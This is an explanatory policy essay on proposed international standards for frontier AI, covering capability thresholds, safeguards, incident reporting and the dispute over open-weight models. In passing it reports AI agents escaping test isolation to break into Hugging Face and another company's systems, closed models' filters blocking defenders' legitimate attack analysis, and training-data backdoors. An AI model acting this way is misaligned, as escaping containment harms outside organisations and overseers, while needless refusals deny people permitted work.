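# International standards for frontier AI: measuring capabilities, requiring safeguards, reporting incidents, and whether to cover open-weight developers

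## What a frontier AI standard is, and what "open-weight" means

International standards for frontier AI are proposed common specifications for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. The standards would cover how to measure what a model can do, which safeguards it needs, and what its developer must report when something goes wrong. Governments, companies and standards bodies have put forward versions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its own, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September 2026.

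Some developers keep their models on their own computers and sell access, while others publish the model as a file that anyone can download. The main dispute is whether the same rules should apply to both, and whether rules written with the richest laboratories in mind would shut out companies that have yet to catch up. These questions are hard to follow without knowing what a standard can compel and what a developer loses when it publishes a model.

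### Standards, frameworks, commitments and laws

A technical standard is an agreed specification of how to measure, do or report something, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) describes international standards as documents that are developed by consensus, approved by a recognised body and reviewed every few years.

The British three-pin plug shows how that changes. BS 1363, a British Standard, specifies the plug's dimensions and requires a fuse inside it. The Plugs and Sockets etc. (Safety) Regulations 1994 create the legal obligation, requiring most household appliances on sale in the United Kingdom to come with a plug that meets BS 1363. The ministers who made the regulations could rely on technical details already worked out by engineers, who had no power to enforce them.

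OpenAI's proposal divides the labour in the same way. National governments would decide whether and how to take the standards into their own law, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the standards would not automatically create licensing, mandatory review before release or an approval requirement. Any government could still write a licensing law that refers to the standard, just as British ministers did with the plug. At home, OpenAI is also asking Congress for mandatory national rules because it believes voluntary commitments are no longer enough, as Lehane (2026) explains in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

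A company safety framework is a document in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer writes the framework for itself and can change it at any time. Ziosi and colleagues compared five of these frameworks with general risk management standards, such as ISO 31000 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and found that each kind of document lacks what the other has. The frameworks are concrete about AI but often don't explain what counts as a risk or why thresholds are set where they are. The standards have a settled vocabulary and decades of use in fields such as medical devices, but they are abstract and were not written for frontier AI. They are also slow to change. ISO reviews its standards every five years, so one approved the month before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would not come up for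 review until late 2027.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise, often made by several companies together at a government's invitation. A company that breaks the promise harms its reputation, while one that breaks a law can be fined or lose the right to sell.

In practice the four overlap. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that includes the thresholds at which it judges that a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill makes a company's own document binding, much as the plug regulations did with BS 1363, except that here the regulated company writes the document and picks the thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows this overlap. OpenAI wrote it around the Californian and European laws and drew on ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A shared standard for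 frontier models would replace the developer's own choice with a text written outside the company.

### How measurement, safeguards and incident reports connect

The proposed standards connect testing, safeguards and incident reporting. A developer tests a model, and if the model reaches a capability threshold (a stated level of ability at which further duties begin), the developer must put a safeguard in place. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or securing the computers that store it. If harm happens anyway, the incident is evidence that the test missed an ability or the safeguard failed, and reporting it lets other developers check for the same fault.

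*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reproduces an example from OpenAI's framework. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In a later statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI asks for a similar rule for all developers, under which none would pass successive thresholds without demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

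Such a rule needs thresholds that different people interpret in the same way. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the British government asked for thresholds based on observations specific enough that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. It conceded that no set of tests was likely to catch every risk reliably, and suggested setting lower "buffer" thresholds so that a developer would act before reaching the dangerous ones.

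The excerpts that METR collected fall short of that ideal. OpenAI measures a model's help to a would-be poisoner against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, which appears to let the threshold rise as rival models improve. The same model could therefore exceed OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's, even if both companies test honestly. This is probably the clearest argument for a common standard, and it matters for open-weight models because the baseline determines how much a release appears to add to what people could already do.

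Incident reporting has the least to build on. Ziosi and colleagues found no explicit treatment of serious AI incidents in the general risk standards they examined, though some company frameworks, including Microsoft's, have channels for reporting them. OpenAI's proposal includes common severity levels and reporting thresholds, NDTV Profit reports, so that countries would classify the same event the same way. According to InfoCom, OpenAI uses the Hugging Face incident as its cautionary example. In July 2026, the isolation around an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking ability failed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as METR described in its investigation that August.

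### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are adjusted in training and determine how the model turns a prompt into a reply. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users access only through a service it controls. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of publishing weights, defines open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure.

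Suppose a developer learns, a month after release, that a criminal group is using its model to plan intrusions into hospital networks. If the model is closed, the group's requests pass through the developer's service, so it can look for the group's pattern of use in the traffic, close the accounts and add a filter the same afternoon. If that fails, it can switch the model off for everyone.

If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot see what people do with it on their own machines. It can take down the download page, but existing copies will keep working. It can publish a corrected version, but the group has no reason to install it. A licence may forbid this kind of use, which might help in court against someone the developer can identify, but it does not stop the model from running. Microsoft concedes in its letter that a developer has no control over weights after releasing them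 and can hardly track down or undo versions that other people have altered.

The distinction between open-weight and closed models is a little less clear than this suggests. A developer may publish a model's weights and also run the model as a paid service, but it keeps those powers only over the service, not the downloaded copies. A cloud company that hosts another developer's open-weight model can also monitor its own customers and cut them off. A closed model can become available to others if its weights are stolen. The British paper warned in 2023 that a high-risk model could do harm through a leak or theft without being released, and Microsoft's letter objects that closed models can also suffer breaches and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

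People often call open-weight models "open source". Developers cannot recall open weights or open-source software once they have released them, but the recipient gets different things. Source code is text that a programmer can read line by line, and anyone who has all of it can rebuild the program. Weights are a very long list of numbers. A recipient can run, probe and further train them, but cannot tell from reading them why the model behaves as it does, and cannot rebuild the model without the training data and code, which the developer may have kept. An open-weight model's licence may also set limits that open-source software licences do not allow.

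One argument in Microsoft's letter cites open-source software as proof that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. Outsiders can study an open-weight model more closely than one they reach only through a service. But they do so mostly by experiment, because the model's behaviour isn't written in code that they could search for a faulty line, as they could with open-source software.

### From Bletchley to the company frameworks

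The plan to measure, report and enforce predates most of the models it would now cover. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed three building blocks: processes for setting standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and mechanisms to ensure compliance. One reason it gave was the difficulty of stopping a model's capabilities from spreading.

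The British government published its paper on emerging processes on 27 October 2023, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper lists nine practices as a potential menu for a very small number of companies and mandates none of them. The central practice, called responsible capability scaling, is for a developer to set risk thresholds in advance, attach specific mitigations to each, and prepare to pause if the mitigations are not ready. The paper neither endorses nor opposes open weights. It includes the choice between offering a model through an API (a connection through which other software can use it) and open-sourcing it in a list of decisions that call for significant care.

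Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit. Four leading developers also agreed to let their models be tested before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet provided access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

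At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies made a more detailed promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents). Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it would stay below them, and publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

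Developers of open models also signed the commitments. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Meta's Nick Clegg mentioned Llama 3, which he called an open-source model, and the head of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute said her organisation was committed to open-sourcing its language models. Evidently neither thought the commitments ruled out publishing weights, and the wording gave them little reason to, since the pledge to secure model weights covers only unreleased ones. In the same announcement, Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments and added that regulation would have to accompany them.

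By December 2025, when METR last updated its comparison, four more companies had joined and twelve had published frameworks. METR identified nine common elements and counted how many of the twelve frameworks contained each.

| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
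| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full capability | 7 |
| Stated timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards on deployment, but three state no capability threshold that would trigger them, and five do not commit to testing in a way that avoids underestimating the model's capabilities. Incident reporting is not a separate element. Most of the frameworks cover the same risks: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

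Six of the original sixteen signatories are missing from METR's list of companies with frameworks, and three of those six, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute, are known for publishing weights. Meta and NVIDIA also publish weights and both have frameworks, so the absences don't show that open-weight developers ignore the exercise. The frameworks have changed since METR's count, which used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. METR's index, *Published company policies*, now lists version 3.1.

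Who a common standard should cover remains unsettled, and there are three competing views. OpenAI and others want a single standard that covers both open and closed models and bases duties on capability, as Business Today reports in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Others want to exempt or protect open-weight release, arguing that early restrictions would stifle competition and deprive defenders of models they need. Their view draws on a letter that more than 270 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, had signed by 3 August 2026. A third group wants separate, stricter duties for open-weight developers, arguing that a developer should have to prove more before publishing weights than before opening a service, because it cannot take the weights back.

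## The case for one capability-based standard for open and closed developers

Supporters of a single standard believe that if two models give a novice the same help with a pathogen, both should face the same tests, even if one is a free download and the other is available only through a paid service. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both take roughly this position. Both companies sell access to closed models, so their proposals deserve close scrutiny for what they would require of competitors that give their weights away.

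### OpenAI's proposal of 21 September

OpenAI wants the United States to lead the work through CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, and through national industry bodies, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. The process would build on AI safety institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. China is not on the list, although open models now come mainly from there, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. In May, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had suggested a body that could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members include China, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

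According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues for a joint effort because national rules on testing and reporting differ, countries struggle to solve a shared problem alone, and some countries have far more expertise than others. OpenAI says these problems apply to both open and closed models. That seems right, because a ministry without its own testers is no better able to assess an open model than a closed one.

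The standards could cover three subjects. The first is progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Developers would measure that progress and how much autonomous research happens inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since mentioned perplexity, a statistical measure, as a way to measure progress, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman rechaza el monopolio en la IA* (2026). The second is how people oversee that work, for example which kinds of automated research a person would have to check straight away. The third is incidents, with common severity levels and rules for tracking and reporting them. An OpenAI official told Curi that the incident standards should cover failures in testing as well as events in the real world (*Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*,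 2026).

Most of this happens inside the company before it releases anything. An open-weight developer can count its research agents, put people in charge of them and report a failed test just as well as a closed developer can, so it is fairly easy to apply the same standard to both at this stage. That gets harder after release, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can use the model for AI research, and the original developer's measurements won't include that work. Incidents may also happen on machines that the developer cannot monitor.

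OpenAI says the standards should be developed in consultation with developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics, and should not favour particular companies, countries or business models. US leadership is slightly at odds with favouring no country. OpenAI responds by pointing to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. Altman said on X that the standards should make sure new companies and open-model companies can compete, according to C5N's *OpenAI pidió que Estados Unidos lidere un esfuerzo mundial por fijar estándares*. Publishing weights is a business model, so a standard that only a hosted service could meet would break OpenAI's condition that standards not favour particular business models.

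Finally, the proposal requires no licence or review before release, which probably reassures open-weight developers more than anything else in it. People worried about open weights will find this part the least reassuring, because the standard alone would not stop a developer from publishing a model that had failed every test.

### Whether Lehane's post fits the proposal

Twelve days earlier, Lehane had asked Congress for mandatory rules. That request is compatible with the later proposal, since a national law could make an international standard binding. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* compares his requests to the European Union's AI Act, with its capability tiers, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment.

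But the September proposal does not show how much OpenAI wants at home. Lehane bases his request on OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise to do it. This mandatory review falls short of a licence because CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the model. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

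OpenAI wants US law, but not the international standard, to impose a review. These positions are compatible, though the distinction is a little legalistic. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, thinks the difference between a test and a permit depends partly on who does the testing. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he welcomes mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency and warns that the classified process in President Trump's executive order could become de facto licensing.

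The two texts agree less on which developers to cover. Lehane wants the rules to apply to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems, and not to startups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. He adds that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", because most open models compete on cost, control and latency (how long a user waits for a reply), not on being the most capable. He also thinks they can help with cybersecurity and serve customers who need to keep their data in a particular place.

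That leaves the open models that do reach the threshold. Suppose Congress sets the threshold at the hacking ability of Astra, the OpenAI model that Lehane cites as a sign of how fast AI is advancing. Two years later, a company with forty employees publishes the weights of a model that hacks equally well. By then the big laboratories have better models, and nobody would call the company well resourced or its model one of the most capable. A rule based on capability would still cover it, but a rule limited to the few at the frontier would not.

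Lehane expects something like this, writing that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier and become broadly available. If the rules cover only the handful, the ability that alarmed Congress becomes available to everyone in a form that nobody can withdraw. If capability determines coverage, the forty-person company needs a CAISI evaluation and possibly an annual audit. For that company, safety policy is then open-weights policy, even if it isn't called that. Lehane says that obligations should be proportionate to capabilities and risks, which favours covering the company, since it is hard to see what "capability-based" would otherwise mean.

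### Amodei's version: test both, ban neither

In July 2026 the US government was threatening to restrict Chinese open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had raised the possibility of sanctions. A White House official had also accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to build its open-weight model Kimi K3. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated one.

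Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to this, because the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to an army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk of this than closed ones, because their developers have so little control over them after release. But he argues that stopping US businesses from using these models wouldn't help much, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

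He proposes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He says that whether open models are riskier, and whether developers can reduce that risk, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open models safer. He says testing would have to be global and include China to be effective, which he thinks may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons.

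Amodei's version is cleaner than Lehane's in one respect, because it would exempt less capable models and mentions startups and academics only as examples of who makes them. The forty-person company would therefore have to test its model. Amodei is also more willing to say that open models might do badly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he rejects the claim in Microsoft's open letter that open weights necessarily make AI safer or help defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population would take years even in the best case.

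But Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. A closed developer could add filters and closer monitoring to its service, then try again. An open-weight developer could retrain the model or keep the weights private. A law that forbade publishing the weights until the model passed would amount to a ban on that model. Amodei rules out a ban on open-weight models "as a category", which leaves room for bans on individual ones.

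There is also reason to doubt the two companies' neutrality. The Decoder relays a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic have privately lobbied to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI signed Microsoft's letter, and notes that both face price pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Restricting models by country of origin would contradict a standard based on capability. It might still be consistent with Amodei's denial, since he denied seeking a ban on open weights and openly supports action against distillation, which he says many open-weight companies practice. In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, Nemitz (2026) points out that OpenAI vigorously opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans from developers of advanced models, and asks whether the company's newer proposals would shield rich incumbents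 from competition. Self-interest doesn't make the argument for neutrality wrong, but it is a reason to check each step of it.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument starts from the claim that harm depends on capability. A model that can find and exploit flaws in a hospital's software endangers the hospital's network whether the model is open or closed, while one that cannot find them poses little danger, however many people download it. A rule based only on how developers release their models would burden thousands of harmless open models and fail to cover dangerous closed ones.

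The objection is that capability only partly determines harm. Harm also depends on who can use the model, what prevents them from misusing it and whether anyone can intervene later. All of these change when a developer publishes weights, as Amodei concedes. Capability is therefore a good way to decide which models to examine, but not enough to decide how much protection each one needs.

The second step is that unequal duties reward less careful developers. Testing and safeguards cost money and delay releases, so a company that skips them gains an advantage over one that does not. In a later post, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI says shared standards are essential if progress is to continue without putting more cautious developers at a competitive disadvantage. The argument is especially strong against exempting open weights, because if a law required expensive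 safeguards only for closed models, a company could avoid the expense by publishing its weights. The law would then reward a release that nobody can undo.

However, equal duties remove this advantage only where governments impose them. A careless developer could work in a country that hadn't adopted the standards, and people everywhere could download its model. A government could block a foreign paid service or its payments, but it would find it much harder to keep out a file that people can copy and pass on.

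In July, Sam Altman proposed an international forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). This incentive to join works only if someone can withhold the technology from those who don't follow the rules, so it weakens as the models that people can download for free improve.

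Third, incidents cross borders. An attack planned with a model in one country can hit a power company in another. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI argues that different tests and different definitions of an incident make it harder for countries to compare risks and respond. Curi reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that reach the level of a national security risk. A warning may never be sent if the two governments disagree about whether an incident is serious.

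This is a good argument for shared definitions, but it doesn't show that open and closed developers should have the same duties. Countries can agree on what counts as a serious incident and still require different things of different developers. The recent cases also come from developers' own tests. The Next Web mentions a series of these cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accessed or tried to access outside systems. A developer can investigate its own tests, but when someone misuses a downloaded model, that person may be the only one who knows. An equal duty to report could therefore produce few reports about open models and make them look safer than they are.

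### A rule that is neutral only in its wording

The most serious objection is that a rule could apply to all developers and still require things that only closed developers can do. For example, a law requiring publishers to be able to correct every copy they had ever distributed would apply equally to website and book publishers, but only the website publishers could comply.

The June blueprint and Lehane's post are detailed enough to check for this problem. The left column below lists what OpenAI asks of developers, plus one promise it makes about its own models. The comparison in the right column follows from the control a developer loses when it publishes weights. OpenAI does not make this comparison.

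| Duty or promise | Could an open-weight developer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluate severe risks and publish a safety framework | Yes |
| Undergo a CAISI evaluation before release | Yes, but it cannot rely on safeguards that users can remove |
| Pay for an annual independent audit | Yes, if it can afford one |
| Secure unreleased weights | Yes, until it publishes them |
| Notify an organisation whose systems a model breaks into during development or testing | Yes |
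| Monitor models for misaligned behaviour | Only in its own training, testing and services |
| Report critical incidents involving deployed models | Only those it sees or hears about |
| Stop deployment when safeguards are inadequate (OpenAI's promise) | Only before publication, since copies keep working |

More than half of the listed duties apply before release, and these are close to neutral between open and closed developers. The duties that continue after release are the problem. Lehane wants the law to require developers to monitor for misaligned behaviour as models gain autonomy and run for longer periods, but he does not say whether this includes models running on customers' machines. If it does, an open-weight developer cannot comply. If it covers only the developer's own use, an open-weight developer can comply, but the public gets much less protection from the open model than from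 the closed one.

The CAISI evaluation has a similar problem. Under the blueprint, CAISI would examine a model's safeguards and the risk of the "deployed system". For a closed model, that system includes the account checks, filters and monitoring around the model. An open-weight model may run in thousands of systems, some with good controls and some with none. CAISI could test the version the developer recommends, but an attacker could use a different one.

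The blueprint handles government use better. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and evaluators would assess each system as the agency deploys it. An agency that ran an open-weight model behind its own filters and logs could get credit for them. That is fairly even-handed because someone is in charge of the deployment, which is not the case when a developer releases weights to the whole world.

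The lack of any power to block a release also affects open and closed developers differently. If CAISI runs late and a model is released untested, a closed developer can still fix or withdraw it when the results arrive, but an open-weight developer can do neither for the copies that people already have. The blueprint sets the same deadline for both, although missing it could do far more damage with an open-weight model.

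OpenAI has left some room to deal with this. The blueprint says that risk assessments and mitigations should fit how a developer deploys its model. The later post quoted by Mint says that standards must accommodate different technical approaches, apply consistently and minimise opportunities for misuse by third parties, and that interpreting them will require some judgment. Those aims are reasonably compatible for a closed model, but the more strictly a regulator interprets "minimise", the less room an open-weight developer has to publish weights at all.

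A standard that requires the same measures from everyone, including monitoring after release and the ability to withdraw a model, implicitly prohibits open weights above the threshold. A fairer version would require the same level of remaining risk and let each developer choose how to reach it. An open-weight developer could then comply, perhaps by removing dangerous knowledge during training or by showing that its model adds little to what people can already do. But it would have to show that the risk stayed low even after users had modified the model and removed its safeguards. It would therefore usually have to prove more than a closed developer with an equally capable model, even if the rule never mentioned open weights.

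## The case for exempting or protecting open-weight release

Many companies that publish open weights or build on them want fewer rules for open release, and some want public money for it. Their best-known statement is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Microsoft and others published on 24 July 2026, days after Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

### The July dispute and the letter

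On 16 July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Within a day, K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It was the first Chinese model to lead that leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

The Trump administration reacted quickly. By 20 July, reporters had learned that it was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Bessent's threat of sanctions followed. It was Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. SiliconANGLE adds that the Commerce Department had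 considered a similar measure in 2025, putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence.

Neither complaint depended on the weights being open. A company could distil Fable and keep the result closed, and the sanctions would depend on where Moonshot is based. The administration favours open models as long as American companies provide them, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. But the sanctions would have hurt American companies that had built products on Chinese weights.

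The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Google, Amazon and SpaceX had joined OpenAI on Microsoft's list by 3 August, but Anthropic had not. Tom's Hardware said that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. This is not quite accurate for Meta, which had made its Muse Spark 1.1 model available through an API on 9 July.

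The signatories mainly ask the US government to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also want lawmakers to treat distillation as a normal technique and to deal with unlawful copying of closed models through narrower laws. They do not ask for an exemption from testing, which may explain how OpenAI could sign the letter and still propose a CAISI evaluation for the most capable models.

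They come closest to an exemption when they ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for a demonstrated harm is reasonable for a hosted service, which the developer can fix after the first harm, but it is too late for weights that people have already downloaded. The request is much easier to defend if harms demonstrated in tests count.

### Nvidia, Meta and an exemption in practice

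Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter in his first post on X. He wrote that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, speed up innovation and enable sovereignty, and that the world needs both closed and open frontier models, according to Noqta (2026). Nvidia sells chips to people who run either kind. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Xi Jinping was making much the same case for openness from Beijing. Xi's support doesn't make Huang wrong, but it makes open weights harder to present as a distinctively American cause.

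Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further in a 6,500-word essay on 10 August, the day Meta launched Muse Glimmer, a family of open models that can run on a laptop, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. He warned against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI, and wants American open models to be the best in the world, according to an August article in Fortune (2026). He thinks this requires removing the hurdles they face, and that even a one-month delay could put American leadership at significant risk, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*. He prefers close cooperation between laboratories and the government to a fixed review period. He offers officials early access to Meta's strongest models, as well as engineers to help patch weaknesses, according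 to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*.

The US government has apparently already adopted an exemption. Its August review framework gives CAISI 30 days of early access to closed frontier models for cybersecurity tests and explicitly excludes open-weight models, according to Forkast, a trade publication. The arrangement is nominally voluntary, but a company could avoid the wait by publishing its weights. Supporters of a single standard worry about this incentive.

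The best argument against an exemption comes from Meta's own models. During a test, Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment, and it then altered another company's internal systems. Meta has since said it will publish the weights of version 1.2. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that letting anyone download the new version is no reason to exempt it from tests the old one would face. Meta also seems to accept that some weights should wait. Earlier in the year it declined to publish those of Muse Spark, citing safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who decides when weights can be released. Zuckerberg has given Meta's independent board the job of approving the safety criteria for releases, but a board can change its criteria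 without asking anyone outside the company.

### Inspection, defence and price

Supporters of open release often begin by arguing that outsiders can inspect an open model and find its weaknesses. Outsiders have found some in Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute describes tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even though these were irrelevant to the coding task.

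But a researcher could run that test through a paid service too. With the weights, the researcher can also look inside the model and retest the same version years later, both without the developer's permission. This access is valuable but has limits. It may be impossible to verify that a language model contains no hidden backdoor, and as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant one, according to research by Anthropic and UK AISI that the Manhattan Institute cites.

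An incident in July supports the argument that open-weight models help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's security team tried to use closed frontier models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, presumably because an account of an attack looks much like a plan for one. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own servers without sending details of the break-in to another company.

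This case is hard to dismiss. A closed developer could offer to lift its filters for defenders it had vetted in advance. That might work for a bank or power company with a large security team, but it would probably work less well for a small hospital that finds an intruder on a Sunday night. Still, Hugging Face's experience shows that defenders need a capable model without obstructive filters. It doesn't show that the developer should be able to publish one untested, and attackers can also download GLM-5.2.

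*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a congressional report that says American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the unit of text that providers charge for) as Chinese ones. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the report's investigators that they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Anysphere used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model.

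Competition between hosts explains part of the gap. Any company with servers can offer an open model, so customers can leave a host that charges much more than its computing costs. A closed developer has no rival selling the same model. The letter's signatories add that customers who hold the weights cannot get locked into one provider.

The price gap is weaker evidence than it looks. A price per token is not the price of a finished task, since one model may need several times as many tokens as another, and the congressional report did not calculate what companies pay to run open models themselves. The Manhattan Institute says that state subsidies helped China gain its position and that Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts to distil American models. If so, others paid part of the cost of developing the Chinese models. Low prices are a reason to avoid needless rules for harmless models,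 but they don't help a regulator decide what to do with a model that can hack into a power station.

### Sovereignty and China's draft export controls

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models, including Fable 5. The department later reversed the order, but governments and companies abroad had seen how quickly they could lose a service they depended on. A downloaded model doesn't carry this risk because its developer can't recall it. This is usually the main complaint against open weights, but it also makes them attractive to foreign governments.

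Lawfare describes three responses to the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a permissive licence and promised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana advertised its own model as free of export-control risk. Large models take much longer than a few days to train, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing, though the marketing presumably appealed to some customers. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the European Union also pointed to the importance of digital sovereignty after the decision.

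The usual reply is that adopting Chinese weights replaces one foreign supplier with another. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, makes this point about Europe, and Asia already has examples. Japan's government helped fund Rakuten AI 3.0, the country's largest model when it came out in March. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen. Both countries can keep using the models they have, but they depend on Chinese companies for new versions of the underlying models.

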